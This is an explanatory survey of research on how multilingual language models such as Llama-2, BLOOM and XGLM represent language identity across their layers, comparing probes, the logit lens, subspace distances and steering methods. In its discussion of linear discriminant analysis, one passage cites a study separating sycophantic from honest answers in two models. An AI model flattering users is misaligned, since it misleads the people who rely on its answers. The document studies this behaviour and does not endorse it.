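# Where multilingual language models encode language identity across their layers, and how this varies by model family and size

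## What does it mean for a layer to encode a language?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads text in any of several languages and predicts how it continues. Developers usually attach no language labels to the training text, but a model that continues French with French has to keep track of the language. It can only do so in the vectors (lists of numbers) that it computes as the text passes through its stack of layers. Researchers have looked for this information in many models, frequently including three openly released families, Llama-2 and XGLM from Meta and BLOOM from the research collaboration BigScience.

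The first and last layers of a multilingual model are usually described as mostly language-specific, and the middle layers as shared across languages. Studies of the middle layers disagree, however, partly because "this layer encodes French" can mean at least four different things.

### One sentence and its translation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and BLOOM has 250,680. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. For simplicity, we assume that "The flower is red" and its French translation, "La fleur est rouge", are four tokens each, one per word.

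The model first replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table, called the token's embedding. In Llama-2-7B, the version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers, a figure known as the model's width. The table has one entry per token, whatever the surrounding text. For example, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that "an" is a common token in English, French and German, and its embedding is the same in all three.

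Then come the layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer adds an update to every token's vector and leaves its length unchanged. For token number i and layer number j, the rule is:

h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

The vector h(i, j) is the token's hidden state after layer j, and the function f_j has two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens, so from the first layer onwards the hidden state of "an" can differ between a German sentence and an English one. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. In the standard form given by Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) in *Language-Specific Neurons*, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it to four times the model's width, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Each unit in the expanded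 stage is a neuron. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, with 30 layers and a width of 4,096, has about 492,000 of them.

The rule above uses only tokens 1 to i, so the hidden state of "La" cannot reflect the "fleur" that follows. "La" could also begin a Spanish or Italian sentence, so if nothing precedes it, no layer can determine the language at that position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix called the output layer (or unembedding), which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. After "La fleur est" the model should favour words like "rouge", and after "The flower is" it should favour "red". The two beginnings mean the same thing, but their last hidden states must differ to produce these different predictions. This is a good reason to expect language to matter in the last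 layers, whatever happens in earlier ones. The relevant language there is that of the next word, which in a translation prompt differs from the language of the words just read.

### Pooling and parallel sentences

In a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a four-token sentence produces 524,288 numbers. Researchers have to condense these to compare languages, and they do it in different ways.

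Mean pooling averages a sentence's hidden states at a given layer. In *ShifCon*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2024) pool the tokens into sentence vectors, then average these over many sentences in one language to get that language's mean at that layer. Wendler and colleagues instead use only the last token's hidden state, because it can draw on the whole prompt and the model predicts the next word from it. The choice matters even in the toy sentence, because only the average includes the hidden state of the ambiguous "La".

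Researchers can also skip pooling and compare individual tokens, but the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *BLOOM (2022)*, the paper that documents the model, reports 1.15 tokens per word for English, 1.17 for French, 1.34 for Arabic and 1.58 for Chinese. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, draw 10,000 tokens from every language for their token-level measures, so that no language counts for more just because its words split into more tokens.

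The topic of the sentences also matters. If the French sample came from cookery pages and the English one from football reports, a difference between their hidden states might come from the topic rather than the language. Parallel sentences, which are translations of one another, remove most of this problem. Holmström and colleagues use 1,012 of them in each of ten languages, taken from FLORES-200, a public translation benchmark. Tang and colleagues instead look for language-specific neurons with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, which is far more text, but the articles in different languages need not cover the same subjects.

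### Four claims about a layer

The weakest claim is that the language of a sentence can be identified from the layer's hidden states. To test this, a researcher trains a linear probe and scores it on sentences it has not seen. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state for each language and picks the language with the highest sum. With ten equally common languages, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so near-perfect accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the information accounts for much of the hidden state or that any later layer uses it.

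A stronger claim is that language identity is prominent, meaning that it accounts for a large share of the variance in the layer or of the distances between hidden states. A probe can identify the language perfectly even when language is not prominent. Suppose each hidden state has only three numbers. The first is +1 for every French token and −1 for every English one. The other two depend only on meaning, and each has a standard deviation of 5. If half the tokens are French and half are English, the first number has a variance of 1 and the other two have variances of 25 each. Language then accounts for 1/51 of the total variance, or about 2%, but a probe that checks the sign of the first number is always right.

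Language barely affects distances in this toy model. Two random tokens are typically 10 units apart if they are from the same language and 10.2 if they are from different languages. If "fleur" and "flower" have the same two meaning numbers, they are only 2 units apart, so "fleur" is closer to its translation than to most French words. A plot of the two most variable directions would not show language at all. Researchers could therefore call the layer language-neutral based on the plot or language-specific based on a trained probe, without making a calculation error in either case.

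Pooling also changes the answer. If we average 25 of these tokens into one sentence vector, the language number stays at +1 or −1, while the variance of each meaning number falls from 25 to 1, provided that the meanings vary independently from word to word. Language then makes up a third of the variance instead of a fiftieth, even though the model hasn't changed. Words in real sentences are related to one another, so the increase should be smaller in practice.

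Real models can come fairly close to the invented model. Holmström and colleagues found that language identity in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lies largely outside the two directions in which the hidden states vary most.

The third claim is that the layer decodes into words of a particular language. The logit lens tests this by applying the output layer to an intermediate hidden state, as though it were the final one, and listing the words the model would then predict. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for the Chinese answer. The final layer correctly ranked 花 first, but some earlier layers ranked "flower" first, although the prompt contained no English.

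Decoding can also fail when the language should be easy to recover. Across the first half of the layers, the lens returned a nearly even spread over the whole vocabulary, with an entropy (a measure of spread) of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. These hidden states come from tokens that are plainly French or Chinese, so the lens's failure to reveal a language is poor evidence that language information is absent. For "flower" in the later layers, Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers work with abstract concepts that happen to lie nearer to English words than to others. Its appearance does not show that the model translates into English and works from that translation.

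The fourth claim is causal, meaning that changing the signal changes the output. A probe cannot establish this, because a model may carry information that no later layer uses, as would happen in the example if every later layer ignored the first number. Researchers have to intervene on the signal. Tang and colleagues identified neurons in the largest Llama-2 model that were active mainly for Simplified Chinese, set them to zero, and asked the model in Simplified Chinese to describe the view from the summit of Everest. The model normally replied in Simplified Chinese, but with these neurons off it produced a jumble of Traditional characters and English phrases. Switching off parts of a network tends to make it worse at something, so such experiments need a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which Tang and colleagues ran.

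These claims are weakly related. If language accounted for most of the variance in a layer, a probe would almost certainly detect it. If changing the signal in a layer changes the output language, the layer must contain the information in some form, though possibly one that a linear probe cannot decode. But a probe can succeed even when language accounts for little of the variance and changing the signal does not change the output language.

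### Three families of models

The three model families are a natural comparison because their developers trained them on different amounts of English, but they also differ in several other ways.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Layers | Width | Training languages | Share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B / 13B / 70B | 32 / 40 / 80 | 4096 / 5120 / 8192 | 27 above 0.005% of the data | 89.7% |
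| BLOOM | 560M / 1.1B / 1.7B / 3B / 7.1B | 24 / 24 / 24 / 30 / 30 | 1024 / 1536 / 2048 / 2560 / 4096 | 46 | about 30% |
| XGLM | 564M / 1.7B / 2.9B / 7.5B | 24 / 24 / 48 / 32 | 1024 / 2048 / 2048 / 4096 | 30 | 49.0% collected, 32.6% after rebalancing |

BLOOM also has a version with 176 billion parameters and 70 layers, but Tang, Zhang, Holmström and their colleagues all study versions no larger than 7.1 billion. BLOOM's total of 46 languages counts Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately.

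A larger model can have fewer layers than a smaller one. XGLM-7.5B has 32, while XGLM-2.9B has 48. Layer 15 is halfway through BLOOM-7.1B, 47% of the way through Llama-2-7B and 31% of the way through XGLM-2.9B. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers gives the normalised depth, which at least puts the models on one scale.

The shares of English are hard to compare directly because they were measured in different ways. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of running an automatic language identifier over the Llama-2 corpus. The identifier put 8.38% of the data in an "unknown" category, part of which is computer code, and no language other than English got more than 0.17%. The BLOOM figure is a share of bytes, about 485 gigabytes out of 1.61 terabytes, while the XGLM figures are shares of tokens. The unit matters because some scripts need more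 bytes per character than others. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) itemises the XGLM data by language, and there English outweighs Russian by 5.4 to 1 in tokens but only 3.3 to 1 in bytes.

XGLM has two English shares because its developers repeated text from the smaller languages to even out the mix. They mistakenly repeated too much text for some of those languages. According to the *XGLM-7.5B* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, Korean rose from 1.2% of the tokens to 8.1%, which puts it second after English and ahead of Russian and Chinese. Holmström and colleagues also use XGLM-4.5B, but Hugging Face's *XGLM-4.5B* page lists 134 training languages, so comparing it with the other XGLM models by size also means comparing different training data.

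A small percentage can still be a lot of text. Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Wendler and colleagues calculate that the 0.17% in German comes to 3.4 billion. XGLM was trained on up to 500 billion tokens, of which 3.6%, or about 18 billion, were German. BLOOM's corpus has no category for German, Russian, Japanese or Turkish. All four are among the ten languages on which Holmström and colleagues compare their models, and XGLM was trained on all ten. When a measure shows that BLOOM and XGLM process languages differently, some of the difference may be because BLOOM's training data included those four languages only by accident.

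### The hypothesis of a shared middle

Wendler and colleagues divide Llama-2's processing into an input space, a concept space and an output space. Tang and colleagues give a similar account, in which the bottom layers bring text from various languages into a common space, that of a well-resourced language such as English, and the top layers turn the result back into each language's own tokens. Work on older models such as mBERT, which represent text but do not generate it word by word, had already suggested that early layers are language-specific and later ones more neutral. The newer accounts add a return to a particular language in the final layers.

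The "shared middle" hypothesis needs to be more precise, because it could mean any of four things about the middle layers. Probes might fail to identify the language. Language might explain less of the variance. The logit lens might return English, or no particular language. Or language-specific neurons might be scarce, so that switching them off has little effect on the output. Probe failure would be by far the most drastic of these, and the other three could all be true even if probes still work.

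Zhang and colleagues doubt that the information ever disappears. They took mean-pooled vectors of translated sentences from layer 15 of Llama-2-7B and plotted them with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled groups. The languages overlapped in one projection and occupied separate regions in another. Both plots show the same vectors, so the overlap in the first does not show that the layer has lost language information. But neither plot reports how much of the variance its directions account for, so we can't tell from them how prominent language identity is. They are also at most weak evidence that language can be recovered, because with thousands of numbers per vector and a few hundred sentences per language, this method can separate even randomly labelled groups. A better test is to train a probe and score it on sentences it was not trained on.

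## How is the region that a language occupies measured?

A probe can distinguish French hidden states from English ones without showing where either set lies. At a given layer, the hidden states of many French tokens form a cloud of points. The cloud has a centre and a spread, and it extends further in some directions than in others. The clouds of two languages can differ in position, shape, or both.

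*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) measures the position and shape of each language's region separately. It studies XLM-R, an older Meta model trained to fill in missing words in text from 100 languages, in the version with 270 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768.

### From a cloud to a subspace

For each of 88 languages, Chang and colleagues ran 512 sequences of web text through the model. Each sequence had 512 tokens, so every layer produced about 262,000 hidden states per language. The average of a layer's hidden states for language A is the language mean, μ_A.

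The next step is to subtract the mean from every hidden state and apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the result. SVD finds the direction in which the centred points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on for all 768 directions. Chang and colleagues kept the first k directions, using the smallest k that accounted for 90% of the language's variance. The language subspace consists of the mean and these k directions.

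Suppose hidden states varied along only two directions, with variances of 4 and 1. The first direction would hold 80% of the variance, so a subspace that must hold 90% would need both directions, while one that must hold 75% would need only the first. The threshold therefore affects the size of the subspace, although Chang and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with thresholds of 75%, 95% and 99%.

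Any hidden state x can then be projected onto the subspace of language A:

Proj_A(x) = V_A V_Aᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_A

The columns of the matrix V_A are the k directions. The formula subtracts the mean from x, keeps only the part of the result that lies along those directions, and adds the mean back. If the two-number language has mean (10, 3) and we keep only the first direction, the point (13, 5) moves to (13, 3).

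Across all layers of XLM-R, the median subspace had 335 dimensions, less than half the model's width. To test whether the discarded dimensions mattered, Chang and colleagues replaced the hidden states at one layer with their projections and measured the model's perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct tokens lower probabilities. Projecting a language onto its own subspace usually raised perplexity only slightly, while projecting it onto another language's subspace raised it a lot. But the second projection also moves the text's representations towards the other language's mean. When the researchers shifted the other subspace to pass through the text's own mean, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace, so most of the increase in those layers had come from the change in mean.

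The measured number of dimensions depends on the procedure as well as the model. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in Llama-3-8B for each of five languages, using the last token of 1,000 sentences per language. They needed fewer directions in the first and last few layers than in the middle. However, their published formula does not subtract the mean first, so a large mean counts as variation in one direction and lowers the total. The count for each language also cannot exceed 1,000, the number of sentences, although the model has a width of 4,096.

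### A distance between shapes

To compare the shapes of two languages, Chang and colleagues used all 768 directions and not just the first k. They computed a covariance matrix for each language, K_A and K_B, which describes how its hidden states spread around their own mean. The subspace distance is:

d(K_A, K_B) = √( Σ log²(λ_i) )

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B. Each one is the ratio of the two languages' variances along one direction. A ratio of 1 adds nothing to the distance, and a ratio of 1/2 adds as much as a ratio of 2.

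If language A has covariance matrix K_A = diag(4, 1) and language B has K_B = diag(2, 1), then K_A⁻¹K_B = diag(0.5, 1). The natural logarithms of 0.5 and 1 are −0.69 and 0, so the distance is 0.69. The calculation does not use the means. If both languages had covariance diag(4, 1) and their means were 20 units apart in the first direction, the distance would be zero, even though a probe would almost never confuse them.

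Chang and colleagues took the formula from Bonnabel and Sepulchre (2008), in *Riemannian Metric and Geometric Mean for Positive Semidefinite Matrices of Fixed Rank*. One advantage is that the distance stays the same if we stretch or rotate the space in the same way for both languages, so it doesn't matter if a model's values are much larger in some dimensions than in others.

However, this distance gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as any other. Suppose we add a third direction to the example, with a variance of 0.0001 in language A and 0.0004 in language B. The distance rises from 0.69 to 1.55, even though the new direction holds less than 0.02% of the variance in either language. Small errors in estimating tiny variances can therefore outweigh real differences in the large ones.

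The formula breaks down if the variance in any direction is zero, so Bonnabel and Sepulchre restrict it to matrices where this does not happen. With one vector for each of the 1,012 sentences in a FLORES-200 sample, at most 1,011 directions can have any variance, while a typical 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 dimensions. Researchers then have to collect more vectors, drop directions or adjust the matrices. Holmström and colleagues, for instance, add a small constant to each language's covariance matrix in a related method that uses means as well as covariances. Chang and colleagues had enough tokens to avoid the problem, and they found low distances between different random samples of the same language.

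The raw distance between two languages' clouds is hard to interpret, but it can be compared with the distance between a cloud and a rotated or rescaled copy of it. In layer 8, Spanish and Chinese were about as far apart as a cloud and a copy rotated by two degrees, or a copy stretched or shrunk by a factor of 1.53 along every axis. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance between languages corresponded to a rotation of less than five degrees or a scaling factor of less than 1.6.

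The effect of a five-degree rotation depends on how elongated the cloud is. In two dimensions, rotating a cloud with variances of 4 and 1 by five degrees gives a distance of 0.18. If the variances are 10,000 and 1, the same rotation gives 6.2. The scaling figure is easier to judge and weakens the case for similarity: multiplying the spread by 1.6 multiplies the variance by about 2.6 in all 768 directions. Raw distances from models of different widths are not comparable, because scaling the spread by 1.53 gives a distance of 24 in 768 dimensions and 54 in 4,096. "Similar" is a fair description of the shapes in XLM-R's middle layers, particularly compared with those in its early layers, but they are not identical.

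### Similar shapes in different places

Chang and colleagues next tested whether the means carry information that the model uses. They took the hidden states of text in language A at one layer, added μ_B − μ_A, and projected the result onto the subspace of language B. Then they ran the remaining layers and checked which tokens the model predicted.

Without any change, 10% of the predicted tokens were in language B's vocabulary, because the vocabularies of different languages overlap. After the shift and projection, the figure was 47%, while the share in language A's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. The shift alone and the projection alone each had a smaller effect. These figures are averages over layers and language pairs, and the results varied a lot between pairs. They are also based only on whether a token belongs to language B's vocabulary, so if B is French, a French token that makes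 no sense in the sentence still counts as a success.

Even so, the experiment is causal evidence that position matters. Languages can have the same shape but sit in different places, so it may be true that they "share a space" only after each language's mean is subtracted. In XLM-R's middle layers, centred hidden states will show much more sharing than uncentred ones.

The XLM-R results may not generalise. XLM-R is a single small model of a type that does not generate text word by word. Of the 88 languages, 52 are Indo-European, which Chang and colleagues say may make languages look more alike than they are. Their web text was also not parallel, so some of the difference between two languages' means may come from what people write about in each language.

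*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the last difficulty by using mathematics problems translated into eleven languages. It covers four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Eleven language means differ from one another in at most ten directions. The researchers found these directions with one set of problems, then measured on a second set how much of the difference between a problem and its translation lay along them. The share was lowest between 51% and 67% of the way through the models, at 24% to 45% depending on the model. More than half of what changed in translation at that depth was therefore not a constant offset between languages. Some of this remainder must come from the wording of the particular problem, so not all of it is language identity.

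A probe trained on what remained after removing the ten directions still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. This is probably because the means shift somewhat between kinds of text, so directions estimated on the first set of problems miss some of the differences in the second.

### Linear discriminant analysis

The directions in which a language varies most need not be those in which it differs from other languages. To find directions that separate languages, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) computes a ratio for each possible direction w:

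J(w) = (gap between the language means along w)² / (variance within each language along w)

It then chooses the direction with the highest ratio. For two languages, this direction is w = S⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B), where S is the average of the two languages' covariance matrices. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which each language varies a lot.

For example, suppose that two languages each have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in a second, and that their means are 4 units apart in both directions. The ratio is 16/100 = 0.16 in the first direction and 16/1 = 16 in the second. The formula for w turns the difference between the means, (4, 4), into (0.04, 4), which points almost entirely along the second direction. If each language's tokens are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the means classifies about 98% of tokens correctly in the second direction, compared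 with 58% in the first. Yet the second direction has less than 5% of the total variance.

The share can be far smaller than 5%. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used LDA to separate flattering answers from honest ones, and the separation was clean in both a Gemma model and a Llama model. The LDA direction accounted for 84.7% of the variance in Llama but 0.1% in Gemma. A clean LDA plot, like the one of Llama-2-7B described earlier, therefore does not show how much of the variance language accounts for.

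With more than two languages, LDA returns several axes, at most one fewer than the number of languages. In *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings*, Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2021) applied LDA to mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and found that roughly 100 dimensions held all the language information they could detect in the last layer. This rules out a single "language axis", but the number of dimensions is close to the number of languages partly because LDA cannot return more.

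Chang and colleagues ran LDA on 4,000 hidden states from each language in XLM-R. Along the first two axes, languages grouped loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last one. The axes were stable across nearby layers: plotting the hidden states from layers 5 to 9 on the layer 8 axes gave nearly the same picture each time. Since every layer adds an update to the hidden state, these layers must be changing it mainly in other directions. This fits a model that retains information about the language while processing other information.

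An axis that separates languages well may not work well for changing the output. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language by adding a vector to its hidden states. The score, out of 100, combines whether the answer is in the right language and whether it is relevant. Adding the difference between two language means scored 84.5 on average over 32 languages, while adding the LDA direction scored 23.6. The comparison is not quite even because the means came from 10 million tokens per language and the LDA directions from 100,000. Still, the gap is unsurprising, since LDA favours directions in which hidden states vary little, and later layers may not respond strongly to those.

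*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi et al., 2025) combines the two methods. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it uses LDA to choose 100 directions, computes each language's mean within them, and adds the difference between two of these means to the hidden states to switch the output language. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) instead finds the 150 directions with the most variance and picks the one that best separates two languages. This guarantees an axis with a reasonable amount of variance, but it would miss any language signal outside those 150 directions.

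### Are language directions independent of one another?

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the direction from one language to another, such as English to French, is unrelated to the direction between another pair, such as German to Spanish. If it were, researchers could change one without disturbing the other. The test covered four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which make 28 pairs, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

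Their directions come from the output layer, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. For each language pair, they collected translated words that are single tokens in both languages, subtracted one token's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences. They compared two directions, a and b, using their "causal inner product", aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance of all the token vectors. This is the same as rescaling the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction ("whitening"), then taking an ordinary dot product. A result near zero means that the two directions are nearly at right angles after this rescaling.

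The 28 directions cannot all be independent, however the model works. Going from English to French and then to Spanish should be the same as going from English to Spanish, so if every pair used the same words, the directions would span at most seven dimensions. If each language had its own vector, all of equal length and at right angles to one another, the English–French and English–Spanish directions would have a cosine of 0.5 because both involve English, while English–French and German–Spanish would have a cosine of 0. Only pairs with no language in common are therefore a fair test of independence.

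For most of those, Marinov and colleagues found values near zero. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) had reported nearly perpendicular directions for different concepts in the output layer of Llama-2. But this is weak evidence of independence, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the method that Marinov and colleagues adapted, shows that directions for random concepts are nearly perpendicular too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the objection.

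Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone can produce this result, and they put more weight on the exceptions. The directions that overlapped tended to involve related languages, which chance would not explain. But the cause may be fairly superficial. German directions, for example, overlapped with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. A comparison with shuffled language labels would help show how much of the pattern reflects language families.

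Their claim about hierarchy is less well supported. They report that the four languages in a family form the corners of a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to a direction for the family as a whole. But almost any four points form a tetrahedron, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* obtained similar shapes for animal categories from a random, untrained output layer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested the right angle with mathematical concepts in two other models. If the right angle held, the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the step from parent to child would be 0, but it was about −0.67, close to the −0.70 for a random, unrelated "parent". That study did not involve languages, but it shows that a test of the family direction should include a comparison with an unrelated parent.

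All 28 directions describe the output vocabulary, and Marinov and colleagues left the question of how independence changes across layers to future work. Evidence from hidden states suggests that related languages overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *CLaS-Bench* found that the mean-difference vectors for Romance languages resemble one another, as do those for Germanic and for Slavic languages. An intervention aimed at Spanish in that model should therefore affect Portuguese more than Japanese.

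## In which layers are languages closest and furthest apart in Llama-2, BLOOM and XGLM?

Zhang and colleagues measured the subspace distance in all three families, using the same sentences in every model. They found that other languages are most similar to English in a run of layers at or slightly after the middle, and least similar in the first and last layers. They took these measurements while developing ShifCon, a method for improving models, and how ShifCon works affects what "similar" means here.

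### Shifting a language to English and back

ShifCon is a method for improving a model's performance in languages other than English. English has the largest share of the training data in all three families, so Zhang and colleagues reason that much of a model's knowledge is easiest to reach from English hidden states. Their method shifts the hidden states of text in another language to where those of English text would be, runs them through several layers, and then shifts them back.

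At the first chosen layer, the method subtracts the language's own mean from every hidden state and adds the English mean. For French, this is:

h̃ = h − v_French + v_English

At a later layer, it does the reverse, using the language means of that layer:

h′ = h̃ − v_English + v_French

For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the French mean is (8, 2) and the English mean is (5, 2). A French token at (9, 4) moves to (6, 4), so it is one unit to the right of the English mean and two above it, as it was with the French mean. The return shift is needed because the last layers have to produce French words.

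Zhang and colleagues wanted to make these shifts in the layers where shifted text most resembles English. To find these layers, they ran 1,000 FLORES sentences per language through each model, measured the distance to English at every layer, and took the 30% of layers with the smallest distances as the low-distance band.

The distance formula includes a term for the gap between the two language means, but the shift reduces that gap to zero. Moving every hidden state by the same vector leaves the covariance unchanged, so the remaining distance is the difference in shape between the original French and English clouds. The low-distance band is therefore where the languages' clouds have the most similar shapes, though they may still be in different places.

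### Where the bands are

Zhang and colleagues list bands for eight models:

| Model | Layers | Low-distance band | Normalised depth | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 11–20 | 34–63% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 11–20 | 34–63% | 48% |
| XGLM-7.5B | 32 | 13–22 | 41–69% | 55% |
| XGLM-2.9B | 48 | 9–23 | 19–48% | 33% |
| XGLM-564M | 24 | 9–16 | 38–67% | 52% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 30 | 14–22 | 47–73% | 60% |
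| BLOOM-1.7B | 24 | 10–17 | 42–71% | 56% |
| BLOOM-560M | 24 | 10–17 | 42–71% | 56% |

The 30% rule fixes the width of each band in advance, at ten layers out of 32 or eight out of 24, so we can't tell from the table whether the shared stretch is longer in one model than in another. The rule doesn't require the layers to be consecutive, but they were in every model, which suggests that each model has a single stretch of layers where the distance between languages is low.

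Among the largest models of the three families, Llama-2's band is the earliest, followed by XGLM's and then BLOOM's. All three bands include the layers from 47% to 63% of the way through the model. The differences are small, since the bands of Llama-2-7B and XGLM-7.5B are offset by only two layers. Distances between languages are similar across the layers within a band, so a different sample of sentences might move its edges by a layer or two.

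Zhang and colleagues conclude that models from the same family have their bands in similar places. They base this on XGLM-7.5B and XGLM-564M, whose bands do match, but the band of XGLM-2.9B ends 48% of the way through the model and barely overlaps with that of XGLM-7.5B in normalised depth. The match is better by layer number, as the bands of XGLM-2.9B and XGLM-564M both start at layer 9. XGLM models may need a certain number of layers to bring languages into a similar shape, however many layers follow, but two models are too few to establish this.

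The early band in XGLM-2.9B is probably real, because Holmström and colleagues found the same thing with another method. They looked for the layer with the most cross-lingual sharing in six of these eight models, and each peak falls inside that model's band. For five of the models this agreement is only weak evidence, because the band also contains the exact middle layer. In XGLM-2.9B the middle layer is 24, just outside the band, and the peak is at layer 11.

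For XGLM, Holmström and colleagues located the peak with Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), a score based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. For BLOOM they used a different score, which they consider unreliable, so the agreement for that model is weaker evidence.

### How different are the shapes?

In XGLM-7.5B, the distance between languages is large in the first layers, falls steeply to a low and fairly flat level in the middle layers, and rises steeply again toward the last. Zhang and colleagues take the flatness to mean that language-specific information changes little in the middle layers, and they speculate that these layers mainly process meaning. A constant distance is consistent with this, but the representations of two languages can also change a great deal while staying equally far apart.

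The shapes differ even within the band, where the distance at layer 16 of XGLM-7.5B is still about 47. If all 4,096 dimensions count equally, that is the distance between a cloud of points and a copy stretched or shrunk by a factor of 1.44 along every axis. The equivalent factor for Spanish and Chinese in layer 8 of XLM-R was 1.53, so the two models are roughly comparable.

Some of the 47 must be sampling error. For independent, normally distributed tokens, two random samples from the same language will typically be this far apart:

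d ≈ width × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two samples. If 1,000 sentences contain about 30,000 tokens, the expected distance in a model with a width of 4,096 is about 33, even though the language is the same. The expected distance is only about 2 for Chang and colleagues, who had many more tokens and a much narrower model.

This error should be similar at every layer of a model, so it doesn't necessarily change where the curve is lowest, but it makes the curve's height hard to interpret. The error also grows with model width, which complicates Zhang and colleagues' observation that distances are higher in XGLM-7.5B than in XGLM-564M.

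It is also unclear which directions the distances include. Zhang and colleagues describe building each covariance matrix from only the directions that hold 90% of a language's variance, but the distance formula does not work on such a matrix, and they do not explain how they dealt with this.

Holmström and colleagues pooled ten languages at the layers of peak sharing and needed 1,690 directions to capture 90% of the variance in XGLM-7.5B, but only two in BLOOM-7.1B. If the distance of 47 comes from 1,690 directions instead of 4,096, the equivalent stretching factor rises from 1.44 to 1.77. Raw distances are therefore a poor basis for comparing families, and if the number of directions also varies between layers, that variation could affect where the valley appears.

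### Does multilingual training isolate languages?

Zhang and colleagues found larger distances between languages in XGLM-7.5B and BLOOM-7.1B than in Llama-2-7B. They suggest that training on large amounts of multilingual data allowed XGLM and BLOOM to learn more isolated representations of each language. This is possible, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show it.

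Vocabulary size is one alternative explanation. Llama-2's vocabulary is much smaller than BLOOM's, so Llama-2 splits many non-English words into more tokens. The same 1,000 sentences then provide more hidden states, which reduces the sampling error. If the non-English sample had 60,000 tokens instead of 30,000, the expected error would fall from 33 to 29, without any difference in how the model represents languages.

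BLOOM's distance may also be high because four of the 13 languages in the ShifCon experiments (German, Russian, Japanese and Turkish) are missing from BLOOM's list of training languages. Any increase they cause would come from too little training in a language rather than too much.

Studies of other models mostly count against the isolation hypothesis. Holmström and colleagues tested the OPT family, which Meta trained mainly on English. On the ILO scale, where 0 is complete separation and 1 is complete sharing, OPT's highest score at any size is 0.15. BLOOM-7.1B reaches 0.40 and XGLM-7.5B 0.24, while Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba trained on 119 languages and dialects, reaches 0.63. However, OPT was trained on so little text in other languages that it may not represent them well enough to share anything. Llama-2 is a stronger model, and its score could be quite different.

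Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, averaged the hidden states of translated sentences and compared the averages with those for English. In the middle layers of two multilingual models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity to English was close to 0.9 for all seven other languages. In the English-centred Olmo 3 7B, it was fairly high for German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian, but lower for Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw, which have little training text. Cosine similarity can be high because all the vectors in a layer point in similar directions, so the difference between models is more informative than the 0.9 figure itself.

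Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, come closer to measuring shape. For 30 languages, they calculated how similar in direction random tokens from the same language are. Tokens from languages with less data tended to be more similar. In the final layer, the correlation between this similarity and the amount of data was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, −0.58 in Qwen3 8B and −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B.

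The difference between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages is thus least consistent in Qwen and Gemma, which have broader multilingual training than Llama. But correlations measure how consistent the difference is, not how large it is. Meyer and Buys also had to estimate the amount of training data from a public web corpus, because the developers do not disclose it.

None of these studies measures the subspace distance in Llama-2, so they do not refute the explanation. Still, it has little support beyond the three models that prompted it. A much better test would be to train models with the same vocabulary and architecture on different mixtures of languages.

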